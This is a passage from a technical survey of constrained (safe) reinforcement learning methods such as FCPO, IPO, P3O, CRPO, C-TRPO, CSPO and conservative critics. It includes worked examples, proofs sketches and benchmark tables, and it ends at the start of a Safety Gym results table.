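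In tests on five simulated robot tasks with ten runs each, CUP met every limit and had the highest return of the methods that did. On a hopping robot, CUP had a return of 2,026 and a cost of 80 against a limit of 83, while FOCOPS had a return of 1,688 and a cost of 102. However, the older methods' scores depend heavily on who ran them. The table gives returns for a walking humanoid with a speed limit of about 20 in both papers.

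| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3,953 | 327 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4,062 | 308 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 471 | 322 |
| FOCOPS | 4,530 | 543 |
| CUP | – | 1,067 |

CUP's lead over FOCOPS in the second column is much smaller than the difference between FOCOPS's own two scores. Later tests by Belouadah and colleagues also gave mixed results. On a running robot, FOCOPS earned a reward of 2,871, compared with 1,841 for PPO-Lagrangian, and both met the cost limit. On a goal-reaching task, FOCOPS earned less than PPO-Lagrangian, 15.6 against 21.8, and its cost of 30.8 exceeded the limit of 25.

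### Splitting the update with ADMM

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that projected policies are often too conservative. Their method, FCPO, returns to a single objective but replaces the hard cost limit with a penalty. Let u(π) be the surrogate cost minus the limit. Each update maximises

reward surrogate − σ × max(0, u(π))

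within the trust region. Every policy in the trust region is now a permitted answer, so the problem has a solution even when the current policy is far over the limit. If σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one.

The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes direct optimisation unstable. FCPO handles it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a technique that splits a problem into easier parts and uses a multiplier and a quadratic penalty to make the parts agree. Here a separate variable z stands in for the violation u(π), and the algorithm repeats three steps:

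1. Improve the policy's reward surrogate minus (ρ/2)(u(π) − z + λ/ρ)², within the trust region.
2. Choose z to minimise σ × max(0, z) + (ρ/2)(u(π) − z + λ/ρ)².
3. Set λ ← λ + ρ(u(π) − z).

The second step has a simple solution, and substituting it into the third gives

λ ← min(σ, max(0, λ + ρu(π)))

This is the standard multiplier rule with learning rate ρ and a cap of σ, except that it uses the estimated cost of the new policy instead of the measured cost of the old one. The quadratic term in the first step also corrects for the current violation. Sun and colleagues therefore compare their method to a PID controller.

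They prove that an idealised version never increases the violation, whatever the starting policy, and never lowers the reward once the policy is feasible. That version includes penalties for the distance between policies, which would force very small steps. If a trust region replaces these penalties, the new policy's cost can exceed the limit by CPO's error term plus any estimated violation that remains. The practical algorithm enforces the trust region more loosely, using PPO's clipped objective and checking the KL divergence only between rounds of gradient steps.

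Sun and colleagues trained FCPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. It earned the highest reward on all eight and met the limit on six, but exceeded it on the two goal-reaching tasks, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. Changing σ from 5 to 40 made little difference. The comparison included CPO, FOCOPS and a PID method, but neither PCPO nor CUP, so it doesn't test the claim that projection is too conservative. Two baselines also have identical means and standard deviations for both reward and cost on the car-circling task, which appears to be an error.

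The final evaluation used deterministic versions of the policies, which roughly doubled the reward on the point-robot circle task, from about 47 in training to 96. The costs in that evaluation were therefore measured on deterministic policies, whereas training applied the cost limit to stochastic ones.

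## Barriers, exact penalties and switching rules

A learned multiplier responds late because violations have to accumulate before it reaches the right size. Several methods avoid this delay by making the weight on cost depend directly on how close the current policy is to the limit. The designer then chooses how the weight varies with that distance, and this choice largely determines whether the final policy's cost is below or above the limit.

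### A barrier inside the limit

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, took their approach from interior-point methods, which solve constrained problems by approaching the boundary from the inside. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) maximises

J(π) + (1/t) × log(d − J_C(π)),

with PPO's clipped surrogate in place of J. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack, d − J_C, shrinks to zero. The setting t > 0 controls how close to the limit this barrier starts to matter.

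On the two roads the objective is 4 + 6p + (1/t) log(0.2 − p), and setting its derivative to zero gives

p = 0.2 − 1/(6t).

With t = 20, the traveller takes the fast road with probability 0.192 and earns 5.15, compared with the optimum of 5.2. The barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(t × slack). At t = 20 this multiplier is 0.5 when p = 0.1, 5 when p = 0.19 and 50 when p = 0.199. The policy settles where the multiplier equals its optimal value, 6.

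The loss of 0.05 is exactly 1/t. Liu and colleagues proved that with m limits the loss is at most m/t. Each limit's weight times its slack is 1/t, so at these weights the dual function is m/t above the barrier policy's return. The dual function is never below the optimal return, which gives the bound. The proof assumes that a point where the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero is the Lagrangian's maximum. This is true in the two-road example but not for neural networks in general.

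In theory, IPO settles at a cost below the limit, and t controls the gap. In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that a larger t raised both reward and cost but slowed convergence. Because reward and cost rise together, they could find a good t by binary search, starting from the largest possible return.

The barrier is undefined for a policy at or above the limit, because it would require the logarithm of zero or a negative number. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that IPO therefore needs a feasible starting policy or a separate recovery procedure. The problem arises even in IPO's own Point-Gather test, where a randomly initialised policy touches about 0.8 bombs per episode, while the limit in the main experiment was 0.1. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this.

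Liu and colleagues ran IPO ten times on each of three robot tasks, and it earned more reward at lower cost than CPO, though CPO converged faster. A primal-dual method matched IPO on one task after a grid search over its settings, but its results varied more during training. When the Point-Gather limit was loosened to 1, IPO and CPO both earned about as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts, but CPO touched about one bomb per episode and IPO about 0.25. The barrier term always increases with slack, so IPO keeps lowering the cost when this doesn't reduce the reward.

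When Belouadah and colleagues later tested IPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, its final cost exceeded the limit on eight, by up to 10. Sampling error is a likely cause, because a noisy cost estimate can let the policy cross the limit, where the barrier gives no direction for getting back.

### A penalty that starts at the limit

Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O), the method of Zhang and colleagues, has no effect inside the limit. It maximises

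J(π) − κ × max(0, J_C(π) − d),

again with clipped surrogates. FCPO later adopted the same penalty. On the two roads the objective rises at a rate of 6 below p = 0.2 and changes at a rate of 6 − κ above it. Any κ above 6 therefore makes p = 0.2 the only maximum. A fixed multiplier can't do this, because it also rewards the traveller for slack.

Penalties with this property are called exact. If λ\* is the optimal multiplier and the duality gap is zero, a policy that exceeds the limit by v has a Lagrangian value J − λ\*v of at most P\*. Its penalised value is therefore at most

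P\* − (κ − λ\*)v,

which is below P\* whenever κ > λ\*. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for κ ≥ λ\*, but equality is not enough. At κ = 6, "always fast" has a penalised value of 10 − 6 × 0.8 = 5.2, the same as the best feasible policy.

The designer can't avoid tuning κ by simply making it huge, though this would work in theory. P3O estimates costs from the old policy's data, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst-case error in the objective grows in proportion to κ. A large κ also makes each correction too big. If the traveller adjusts p by 0.01 times the gradient, p rises by 0.06 whenever it is at or below the limit.

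| κ | Change in p above the limit | Average p in the long run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.23 | 5.38 |
| 20 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 5.02 |
| 60 | −0.54 (stops at 0) | 0.12 | 4.72 |

When κ is just above 6, the policy drifts back slowly and spends most of its time slightly over the limit, whereas at κ = 60 a single correction sends the traveller back to the slow road. P3O can therefore err on either side of the limit, depending on κ, and smaller steps reduce both errors.

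Since nobody knows λ\* in advance, Zhang and colleagues suggest increasing κ gradually up to a cap, or rescaling the advantages to a standard size so that one value of κ suits many tasks. They used κ = 20. On Ant-Circle, with a cost limit of 50, P3O achieved a reward of 254 at a cost of 46. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian stayed well below the limit, with rewards of 232 and 190 at costs of 35 and 28. CPO achieved a reward of 214 but exceeded the limit, with a cost of 58. On Point-Gather, P3O had the highest reward, but its cost of 0.51 was slightly above the limit of 0.5.

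Additional limits can be handled by adding only a penalty term for each. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with one limit for hazard zones and another for pillars. An agent trained with only one of the penalties met the corresponding limit but broke the other, while an agent trained with both penalties met both limits. Before training, the agent often entered hazard zones but rarely reached a pillar, so it initially broke the hazard limit and met the pillar limit.

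### Switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation, introduced in *CRPO* (2020), has no penalty at all. After each batch it compares the estimated costs with their limits:

1. If every cost is at most d + h, where h is a small tolerance, it takes an ordinary step to raise reward.
2. Otherwise it picks a limit that the policy exceeds by more than h and takes a step to lower that cost, ignoring reward.

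This resembles CPO's recovery step, but CPO recovers only when no policy in the trust region can meet the limit. There is no multiplier to initialise or tune, and the response to a violation is immediate.

The tolerance makes a simple convergence argument possible. Suppose return is concave and cost convex in the parameters, no gradient is longer than G, and training starts at a distance D from the optimum. A step of size a changes the squared distance to the optimum by at most

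a²G² − 2a × (how much worse the current policy is than the optimum on the quantity that the step targets).

For a reward step, the amount in brackets is the shortfall in return. For a cost step, it is more than h, because the current cost is above d + h and the optimum's cost is at most d. The squared distance can't fall below zero, so with T steps of size D/(G√T) and a tolerance of h = DG/√T, the steps can't all be cost steps, and the average shortfall in return over the reward steps is at most h.

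CRPO reaches the same 1/√T rate for tabular policies with natural policy gradient steps, even though return is not concave for most policies. Its guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from those that preceded a reward step. Each of these policies had an estimated cost of at most d + h, so each one meets that limit up to estimation error. NPG-PD's guarantee bounds the average cost, which lets safe policies offset unsafe ones. CRPO's reward guarantee is still an average, and it doesn't cover the last policy.

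CRPO exceeds the cost limit d, and h controls by how much. In the two-road example, with steps of 0.01 times the gradient and h = 0.02, p rises from 0.22 to 0.28 in one reward step and returns to 0.22 in six cost steps. The policy that CRPO returns has a cost of 0.22, but the policies it visits during training have an average cost of 0.25. A designer who needs the returned policy to stay within the original limit can set the algorithm's limit to d − h.

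CRPO also depends more on small steps than multiplier methods do. If the traveller changed policy completely at every step, CRPO would alternate between the fast and slow roads and average a cost of 0.5. The multiplier cycle averages 0.2, because λ reflects how large the earlier violations were.

### Reshaping the trust region

IPO stops short of the optimum because it changes the objective. Constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), from Milosevic and colleagues, keeps the original objective and puts the barrier into the measure of distance between policies. A policy change that uses up slack therefore counts as a longer step, and its measured length increases as the slack shrinks.

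In the notation used for CPO, with b for the cost gradient and s for the current slack, the practical update maximises gᵀx subject to

½xᵀHx + β(bᵀx)²/(2s) ≤ δ.

The first term is TRPO's KL limit. The second comes from a barrier function, which is s log s in the experiments. This second term grows without bound as s approaches zero. β controls its strength, and the full update becomes CPO's as β approaches zero.

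The difference shows in the two-parameter example, where g = (1, 0), b = (1, 1), H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.02. With β = 1, the predicted changes are as follows.

| Slack | CPO: reward | CPO: cost | C-TRPO: reward | C-TRPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.179 | +0.134 |
| 0.3 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.150 | +0.035 |
| 0.1 | +0.182 | +0.100 | +0.145 | +0.013 |
| Almost 0 | +0.141 | 0 | +0.141 | 0 |

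With a slack of 0.3, C-TRPO uses about an eighth of the slack, while CPO uses two thirds, but C-TRPO still gets three quarters of the reward gain. It starts moving alongside the cost limit well before reaching it, which leaves more room for errors in the next cost estimate.

Milosevic and colleagues analysed an idealised version with exact values and infinitely small steps. They proved that if it starts from a policy strictly inside the limit, it never leaves the feasible set and converges to an optimal feasible policy. On the two roads, p would approach 0.2 without ever reaching it, at a speed proportional to the remaining slack. The theorem assumes that the policy class can represent every policy and that every policy has some chance of visiting each state.

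The barrier is weaker in practice than in theory. In theory, the distance to a policy on the limit is infinite. The implementation measures the distance in the opposite direction, so with the function s log s, the barrier term for reaching the limit is only βs, where s is the current policy's slack. A policy whose slack is well below δ/β can therefore reach the limit in a single update.

When sampling errors push the policy's cost over the limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps like CPO's until the cost falls to 80% of the limit, so with a limit of 25, recovery ends at 20. Without this margin, a policy that starts unsafe can get stuck at the limit. Milosevic and colleagues also added the margin to CPO, where it reduced violations, but C-TRPO without the margin still had lower cost regret than CPO with it.

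C-TRPO was compared with nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the final return and cost regret for three of the ten algorithms. The first four tasks have speed limits, and the other four are navigation tasks.

| Task | Return: CPO | Return: C-TRPO | Return: P3O | Regret: CPO | Regret: C-TRPO | Regret: P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 | 3,099 | 3,123 | 1,324 | 244 | 11 |
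| Half-cheetah | 2,824 | 2,834 | 3,020 | 1,142 | 105 | 228 |
| Humanoid | 5,570 | 5,513 | 5,492 | 117 | 186 | 0 |
| Hopper | 1,696 | 1,669 | 1,634 | 3,568 | 1,056 | 14 |
| Car, circle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 0.9 | 2,247 | 1,466 | 1,368 |
| Point, goal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 5.7 | 2,532 | 2,460 | 1,215 |
| Point, push | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2,701 | 2,626 | 832 |
| Car, buttons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6,067 | 6,300 | 12,134 |

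C-TRPO matched CPO's return on almost every task. Its regret was much lower than CPO's on three of the speed-limited robots and about a third lower on the circle task, but nearly the same on the other three steering tasks. P3O obtained very little reward on the circle and goal tasks, which fits Milosevic and colleagues' conclusion that it achieves low regret by sacrificing reward. On the speed-limited robots, however, it kept nearly all the reward and, except on the half-cheetah, had almost no violations.

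Whether C-TRPO ends above or below the cost limit also depends on the task. Its final costs were between 12 and 20 on the speed-limited robots, but 27, 30 and 37 on the push, goal and button tasks, where the usual limit is 25. In the later tests by Belouadah and colleagues, C-TRPO was below the limit on all five speed-limited robots and above it on three of four navigation tasks.

Raising β makes C-TRPO more cautious. Values up to 1 did not reduce the return on most tasks, while higher values did, partly because the estimate of the barrier term is noisy. Regret rose as Milosevic and colleagues added more noise to the cost estimates for the ant. Poor cost estimates could therefore explain the weaker results on the steering tasks, although the experiments don't test this directly.

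### Helping a slow multiplier

Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), from Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the learned multiplier and adds a correction for the period before it catches up. Let u be the estimated cost of the new policy minus the limit. Each update maximises

reward surrogate − λu − (α/2) × max(0, u)²/‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient at the start of the update. After each batch, λ changes by the standard rule.

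The total weight on cost is then λ + α × max(0, u)/‖b‖². The second term is positive whenever the policy exceeds the limit and zero otherwise. It acts like the quadratic term in an augmented Lagrangian, except that it shrinks as the cost gradient b gets longer. For a violation u of 10, it adds 10α to the weight when b has length 1 and 0.4α when b has length 5. When the gradient is long, even a small step reduces cost a lot, so a strong correction would overshoot.

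The formula comes from PCPO's parameter-distance correction, scaled to remove a fraction α of the violation. In practice α is only a relative strength, because the optimiser multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate. The size of the correction doesn't depend on the reward. On the two roads, where the cost gradient is 1, it adds at most 0.8α to the weight, so λ must still supply most of the required weight of 6. While p is above 0.2, the correction also adds a friction term αṗ to the spring equation, which makes the swings die away. The correction is zero for every feasible policy, so it doesn't move the constrained optimum.

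Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. CSPO's average final cost met the limit on all nine tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. Its lead over a quadratic penalty without the steepness correction was sometimes small, as on the point robot's goal task, where CSPO's return was 23.8 and the quadratic penalty's was 23.1. On the half-cheetah, CSPO's return was only 2,008, far below that of FOCOPS.

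The length of a violation is a more direct test of the delay. On the goal task, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs (of 20,000 steps each) to get back under the limit, compared with 4.1 for the quadratic penalty, 6.5 for PID control and 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks, and the quadratic penalty was fastest on the other three. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. CSPO had fewer than PPO-Lagrangian on seven tasks, about the same number on the ant and more on the point robot's button task.

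CSPO's final cost was just below the limit on the navigation tasks (23 to 24) and far below it on some of the running tasks (7 for the hopper and 5 for a swimming robot). A larger α shortens violations but temporarily suppresses reward. Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for navigation and running but gave P3O and IPO one penalty setting each for all nine tasks, which may have favoured CSPO. They also tried setting α automatically, as the violation divided by the limit. This controlled cost about as well as the fixed values but did not consistently improve reward.

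## Cautious cost estimates and tightened limits

The methods described so far compare an estimate of cost with the limit. If the estimate is too low, the resulting policy can be unsafe even when the method uses small policy steps, a projection or a barrier.

Rare accidents are easy to underestimate. A policy that causes an accident in 3% of episodes has a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 episodes without one. At 95% confidence, 100 safe episodes therefore rule out only accident rates above about 3%. With n safe episodes, the limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe episodes.

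Training biases cost estimates downwards because the policy moves towards actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions both have an expected cost of 10, and a critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 7 or 13. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 8.5. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, measured this bias on navigation tasks where costs are rare, using algorithms that learn from stored data. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the policies exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues concluded that underestimation was a bigger obstacle on these tasks than the way the agent explored.

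### Critics trained to overestimate

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a critic to err on the high side. A failure, such as a robot falling over, costs 1 and ends the episode. Expected cost is then the probability of failure, and d is the highest probability allowed. The critic Q_C(s,a) estimates the probability of failure after action a in state s, and training minimises

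α × [ average Q_C over recorded actions − average Q_C over the current policy's actions ] + ½ × average of (Q_C − target)²

The target is the observed cost plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step, so the squared term is ordinary critic training. The term in brackets raises the estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the data.

For a critic stored as a table, setting the derivative to zero shows the size of the effect. If β(a|s) is the share of action a among the recorded actions in state s, then

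Q_C(s,a) = target + α × ( π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1 )

With α = 0.01, the estimated risk rises by 0.09 for an action that makes up 5% of the data but 50% of the policy's choices. The estimate falls for any action that makes up a smaller share of the policy's choices than of the data. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but not for every action. This adjustment disappears when all the data come from the current policy.

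The agent uses the critic twice. During policy updates, the overestimated cost advantages replace the usual ones in a trust region step with a learned multiplier. While acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and rejects it if Q_C exceeds

(1 − γ) × (d − failure rate in the previous round)

It then draws again. If none of 100 draws passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002.

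Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure after each update is at most

d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1 − γ)²

The last term comes from CPO's bound, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. A large enough Δ could cancel the CPO term, but at δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it would have to be 14 times ε_C, the largest expected cost advantage in any state.

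The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including driving through a maze with traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and walking on four legs. With a failure limit of 3% and four runs per task, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training, because the critic needs examples of failures to learn to predict them.

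*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) applied the same loss to a critic that predicts a distribution of total costs. The agent draws several actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. On two Safety Gym navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, it earned the highest return of six methods and had fewer violations during training.

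Li and colleagues make their cost estimate cautious by using several critics, each of which predicts a range of possible total costs. They pool the predictions, discard the lowest ones and average the rest. If the pooled predictions are 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12, the average is 4, and dropping the two zeros raises it to 6. This worked well on running tasks with a speed limit. On navigation tasks, discarding too many predictions could hold back learning, so they kept all the predictions and used a tail-risk estimate instead.

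### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent with a finite table of states can base its caution on how often it has tried each action. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, introduced an algorithm called OptPess-LP that does this. There are S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, and the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. After N(s,a) tries of an action at a given step of the episode, its estimates have a margin of error

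β(s,a) = √( Z / max(1, N(s,a)) )

where Z is a logarithmic factor that grows with the confidence required. The algorithm then plans with two altered estimates:

cost used = estimated cost + (1 + HS) × β(s,a)

reward used = estimated reward + [ 1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/(d − d₀) ] × β(s,a)

Here d₀ is the cost of a policy already known to be safe. The factor 1 + HS in the cost bonus allows for an error of β in the cost itself and in each of the S transition probabilities, each of which affects a future cost of up to H. A policy that meets the limit at these inflated costs also meets it at the true costs, with high probability. The reward bonus is needed because inflated costs discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions.

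At first, the bonuses may be so large that no policy passes the test. The agent therefore runs the known safe policy until that policy's inflated cost falls below (d + d₀)/2. From then on, it solves a linear program before each episode to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass.

Suppose the traveller choosing between the two roads knows that the slow road is safe, correctly estimates the fast road's cost as 1, and adds a bonus of 10/√N to that estimate after N fast trips. After 100 fast trips the bonus is 1, so the traveller plans with a cost of 2 and sets p to 0.1, for a reward of 4.6. After 10,000 fast trips the bonus is 0.1, p is 0.18 and the reward is 5.09. The true expected cost always stays below 0.2.

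*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) added a second kind of optimism, in which the planner also picks the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced DOPE+, which uses a smaller cost bonus that is still large enough to be safe. The paper also fixed a gap in DOPE's proof, which needs a bonus that never grows as data accumulate, although the original formula doesn't ensure this.

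The table shows how the reward regret, the total shortfall against the best feasible policy, grows with the size of the problem, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. OptCMDP, an earlier method, uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost.

| Algorithm | Reward regret | Cost regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | H³S√(SAK)/(d − d₀) | 0 |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/(d − d₀) | 0 |
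| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S√(AK)/(d − d₀) | 0 |

A zero means that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. All three zero-violation methods need a safe policy to start from, and their regret bounds grow as that policy's cost approaches the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to problems with linear function approximation, where features replace the table of states. Its agent runs the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

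### Limits set below the true one

A simpler form of caution is to train towards a limit of d − κ instead of d. CPO's cost shaping had a similar effect by raising the cost. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, worked out how large κ must be for a multiplier method with finitely many states. After T samples, the method's averaged policy can miss its target by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. They therefore set

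κ = 2c/(1 − γ) × √( mSA log(SA) / T )

where m is the number of limits and c is a constant. The margin is large enough to cover the error, so the policy meets the original limit, and quadrupling the number of samples halves the margin.

The loss of reward is also easy to bound. Suppose some policy has a cost at least φ below the limit, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Mixing a share κ/φ of that policy's occupancy measure into the optimal one lowers the cost by at least κ and the return by at most κ/φ. The loss therefore also shrinks like 1/√T. So the method of Bai and colleagues needs about 1/ε² samples to get within ε of the best return with no violation, while the best earlier method needed about 1/ε⁵.

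On the two roads, a margin of 0.05 lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.15. The cost of "always slow" is 0.2 below the original limit, so the traveller meets the new limit by following "always slow" a quarter of the time and the original optimal policy otherwise. The reward falls from 5.2 to 4 + 6 × 0.15 = 4.9. This loss of 0.3 equals the margin times the optimal multiplier of 6, so a margin reduces reward most where the Pareto frontier is steep. On the goal-reaching task whose frontier Spoor and colleagues traced, each unit of allowed cost added about 1.2 to the return. If the frontier is roughly straight there, training to a limit of 20 instead of 25 would reduce the return of 23.8 by about 6.

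The guarantee covers only the final averaged policy, not the behaviour that produced the data. It bounds the cost averaged over repeated runs of the algorithm, so a single run could still produce an unsafe policy. It also assumes a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Bai and colleagues tested the method on a small queue with two limits, averaging over 200 runs. With the margin, average costs stayed strictly within both limits, and the reward was about the same as without it. They set c to 0.02 for this test, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable constant exists.

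Liu and colleagues use a shrinking margin when a policy with cost d₀ is known to exist but the policy itself is unknown. Their second algorithm, a primal-dual method, tightens the limit in episode k by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√k. This keeps the total violation below a bound that does not depend on the length of training. The total is a signed sum, so episodes below the limit can offset violations. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee without such offsetting. With high probability, every policy after an initial estimation phase is safe.

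Requiring zero violation can take much more data. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), an agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. Finding a policy with no violation takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ measures how far below the limit a policy can get. With 10-step episodes (H = 10) and ζ = 1, that is 100 times as many.

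### Learning from fixed data

Sometimes an agent can't try actions itself and must learn from a fixed record of what others did, such as a log of human driving. An action missing from the log may be harmless or fatal, and the agent can't work out which from the log alone. Conservative Q-learning, a method for fixed data, therefore underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted its loss in "Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration", reversing the sign to overestimate the risk of such actions.

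COptiDICE, which Jongmin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2022, works with occupancy measures. It learns a weight for each recorded state-action pair, equal to how often the pair would occur under the new policy divided by how often it occurs in the data. Averaging the recorded costs with these weights estimates the new policy's cost without running it. Because the sample may be small or unrepresentative, COptiDICE applies the cost limit to an upper estimate, which it gets by giving costly transitions extra weight. Reweighting cannot reveal a danger that is absent from the data, so if no recorded step has a cost, the upper estimate is also zero.

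Cautious training on fixed data can also provide the safe starting policy that methods like DOPE assume. For one experiment in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on two million recorded steps from Safety Gym's simplest goal task, penalising it for entering situations that the data covered poorly. The resulting policy met the limit but left room for improvement, so they used it as a fallback while a second policy learned by trial and error.

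Their algorithm, SOOPER, trains several neural networks to predict what happens next and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Before each action it adds up two quantities:

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy

The pessimistic cost estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty at every future step. If this estimate plus the cost already incurred reaches the limit, the fallback policy takes over. Suppose the limit is 25, the robot has already incurred 10, the model predicts a further 8, and the uncertainty penalty is 9. The total is 27, so the fallback policy takes over. After more training, the penalty might drop to 3, which would lower the total to 21 and allow the same action.

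Wendl and colleagues proved that every policy SOOPER runs meets the limit with high probability, and that the average shortfall in reward shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the fallback policy is safe and that the uncertainty estimates are reliable. Fixed data alone can't establish that the fallback policy is safe, for the same reason that 100 safe episodes can't rule out a 2% accident rate.

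SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in the experiments, both when the fallback was trained on recorded data and on five tasks where it was trained in a simulator with the wrong physics. Wendl and colleagues also started with a simulator-trained policy and trained it further on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled its reward without exceeding the cost limit.

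### Too much caution

If an agent avoids an action because its cost is uncertain, it collects no data about that action, so the cost stays uncertain and the agent keeps avoiding the action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss can have this effect because the ratio π/β grows as an action becomes rarer in the data.

When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, its cost bonuses were so large that it kept using the known safe policy for long stretches, and its regret grew linearly. DOPE switched to better policies sooner on both problems they describe, also without violating the constraints. Starting from a less conservative safe policy reduced DOPE's regret further, but only moderately.

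Even DOPE's theory calls for about S²AH⁴/(d − d₀)² episodes with the safe policy before the algorithm tries any other. One of the test problems, a video-streaming buffer, had 21 states (S), 2 actions (A), 10-step episodes (H), a cost limit of 5 (d) and a safe policy with a cost of 1 (d₀). For this problem, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces ORAC, a method for neural networks that learns a cautious policy but collects data with a bolder one. The bolder policy is based on high reward estimates and low cost estimates where the critics' predictions are uncertain. This produces more informative data, but ORAC does not enforce the cost limit while collecting it.

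Li and colleagues add that control in their method, COX-Q. When the estimated cost is below the limit, COX-Q explores in the direction of higher reward but shortens any step that would take the estimate over the limit. When the estimate is already over the limit, it looks for a direction that lowers cost without lowering reward. On the running tasks, this kept the cost incurred during data collection near or below the limit. It made little difference on the navigation tasks, because reward and cost rarely conflicted there.

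They also tested the methods in simulated traffic with a cost limit close to zero, running each trained policy 2,000 times. The ORAC version used the same type of critic as COX-Q. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Scenario | Collisions: ORAC | Collisions: COX-Q | Timeouts: ORAC | Timeouts: COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 97 | 99 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
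| T-junction | 28 | 21 | 86 | 5 |

In the overtaking scenario, the ORAC car timed out in 44% of runs but had almost as many collisions as the COX-Q car, so its hesitation made it hardly any safer. It also had more collisions and departures from the road during training, with 3,215 compared with 1,665 for COX-Q. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these scenarios, so part of the difference may be chance.

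## Measured trade-offs between reward and violation

Papers that introduce a method usually report that it beats other methods on tasks and settings that its inventors chose. Benchmarks give a fairer comparison by running many methods on the same tasks, but the results still depend on the cost limit, the tuning and the code.

### Safety Gym and the reversal over CPO

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym around three simulated robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car steers with two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the highlighted button among several, and pushing a box to a goal. The robot may have to avoid hazard zones, vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. Each pairing of robot and task has a sparse and a dense layout, giving 18 constrained environments.

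Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 Safety Gym environments, with three runs each. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so the robot could be unsafe in up to 2.5% of steps. Later papers have mostly kept that limit. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 in every column. "Violation" is the final policy's excess over the limit. If PPO's cost were 125, for example, a violation of 0.59 would mean a cost of 84. "Cost rate" measures cost over all of training.

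| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
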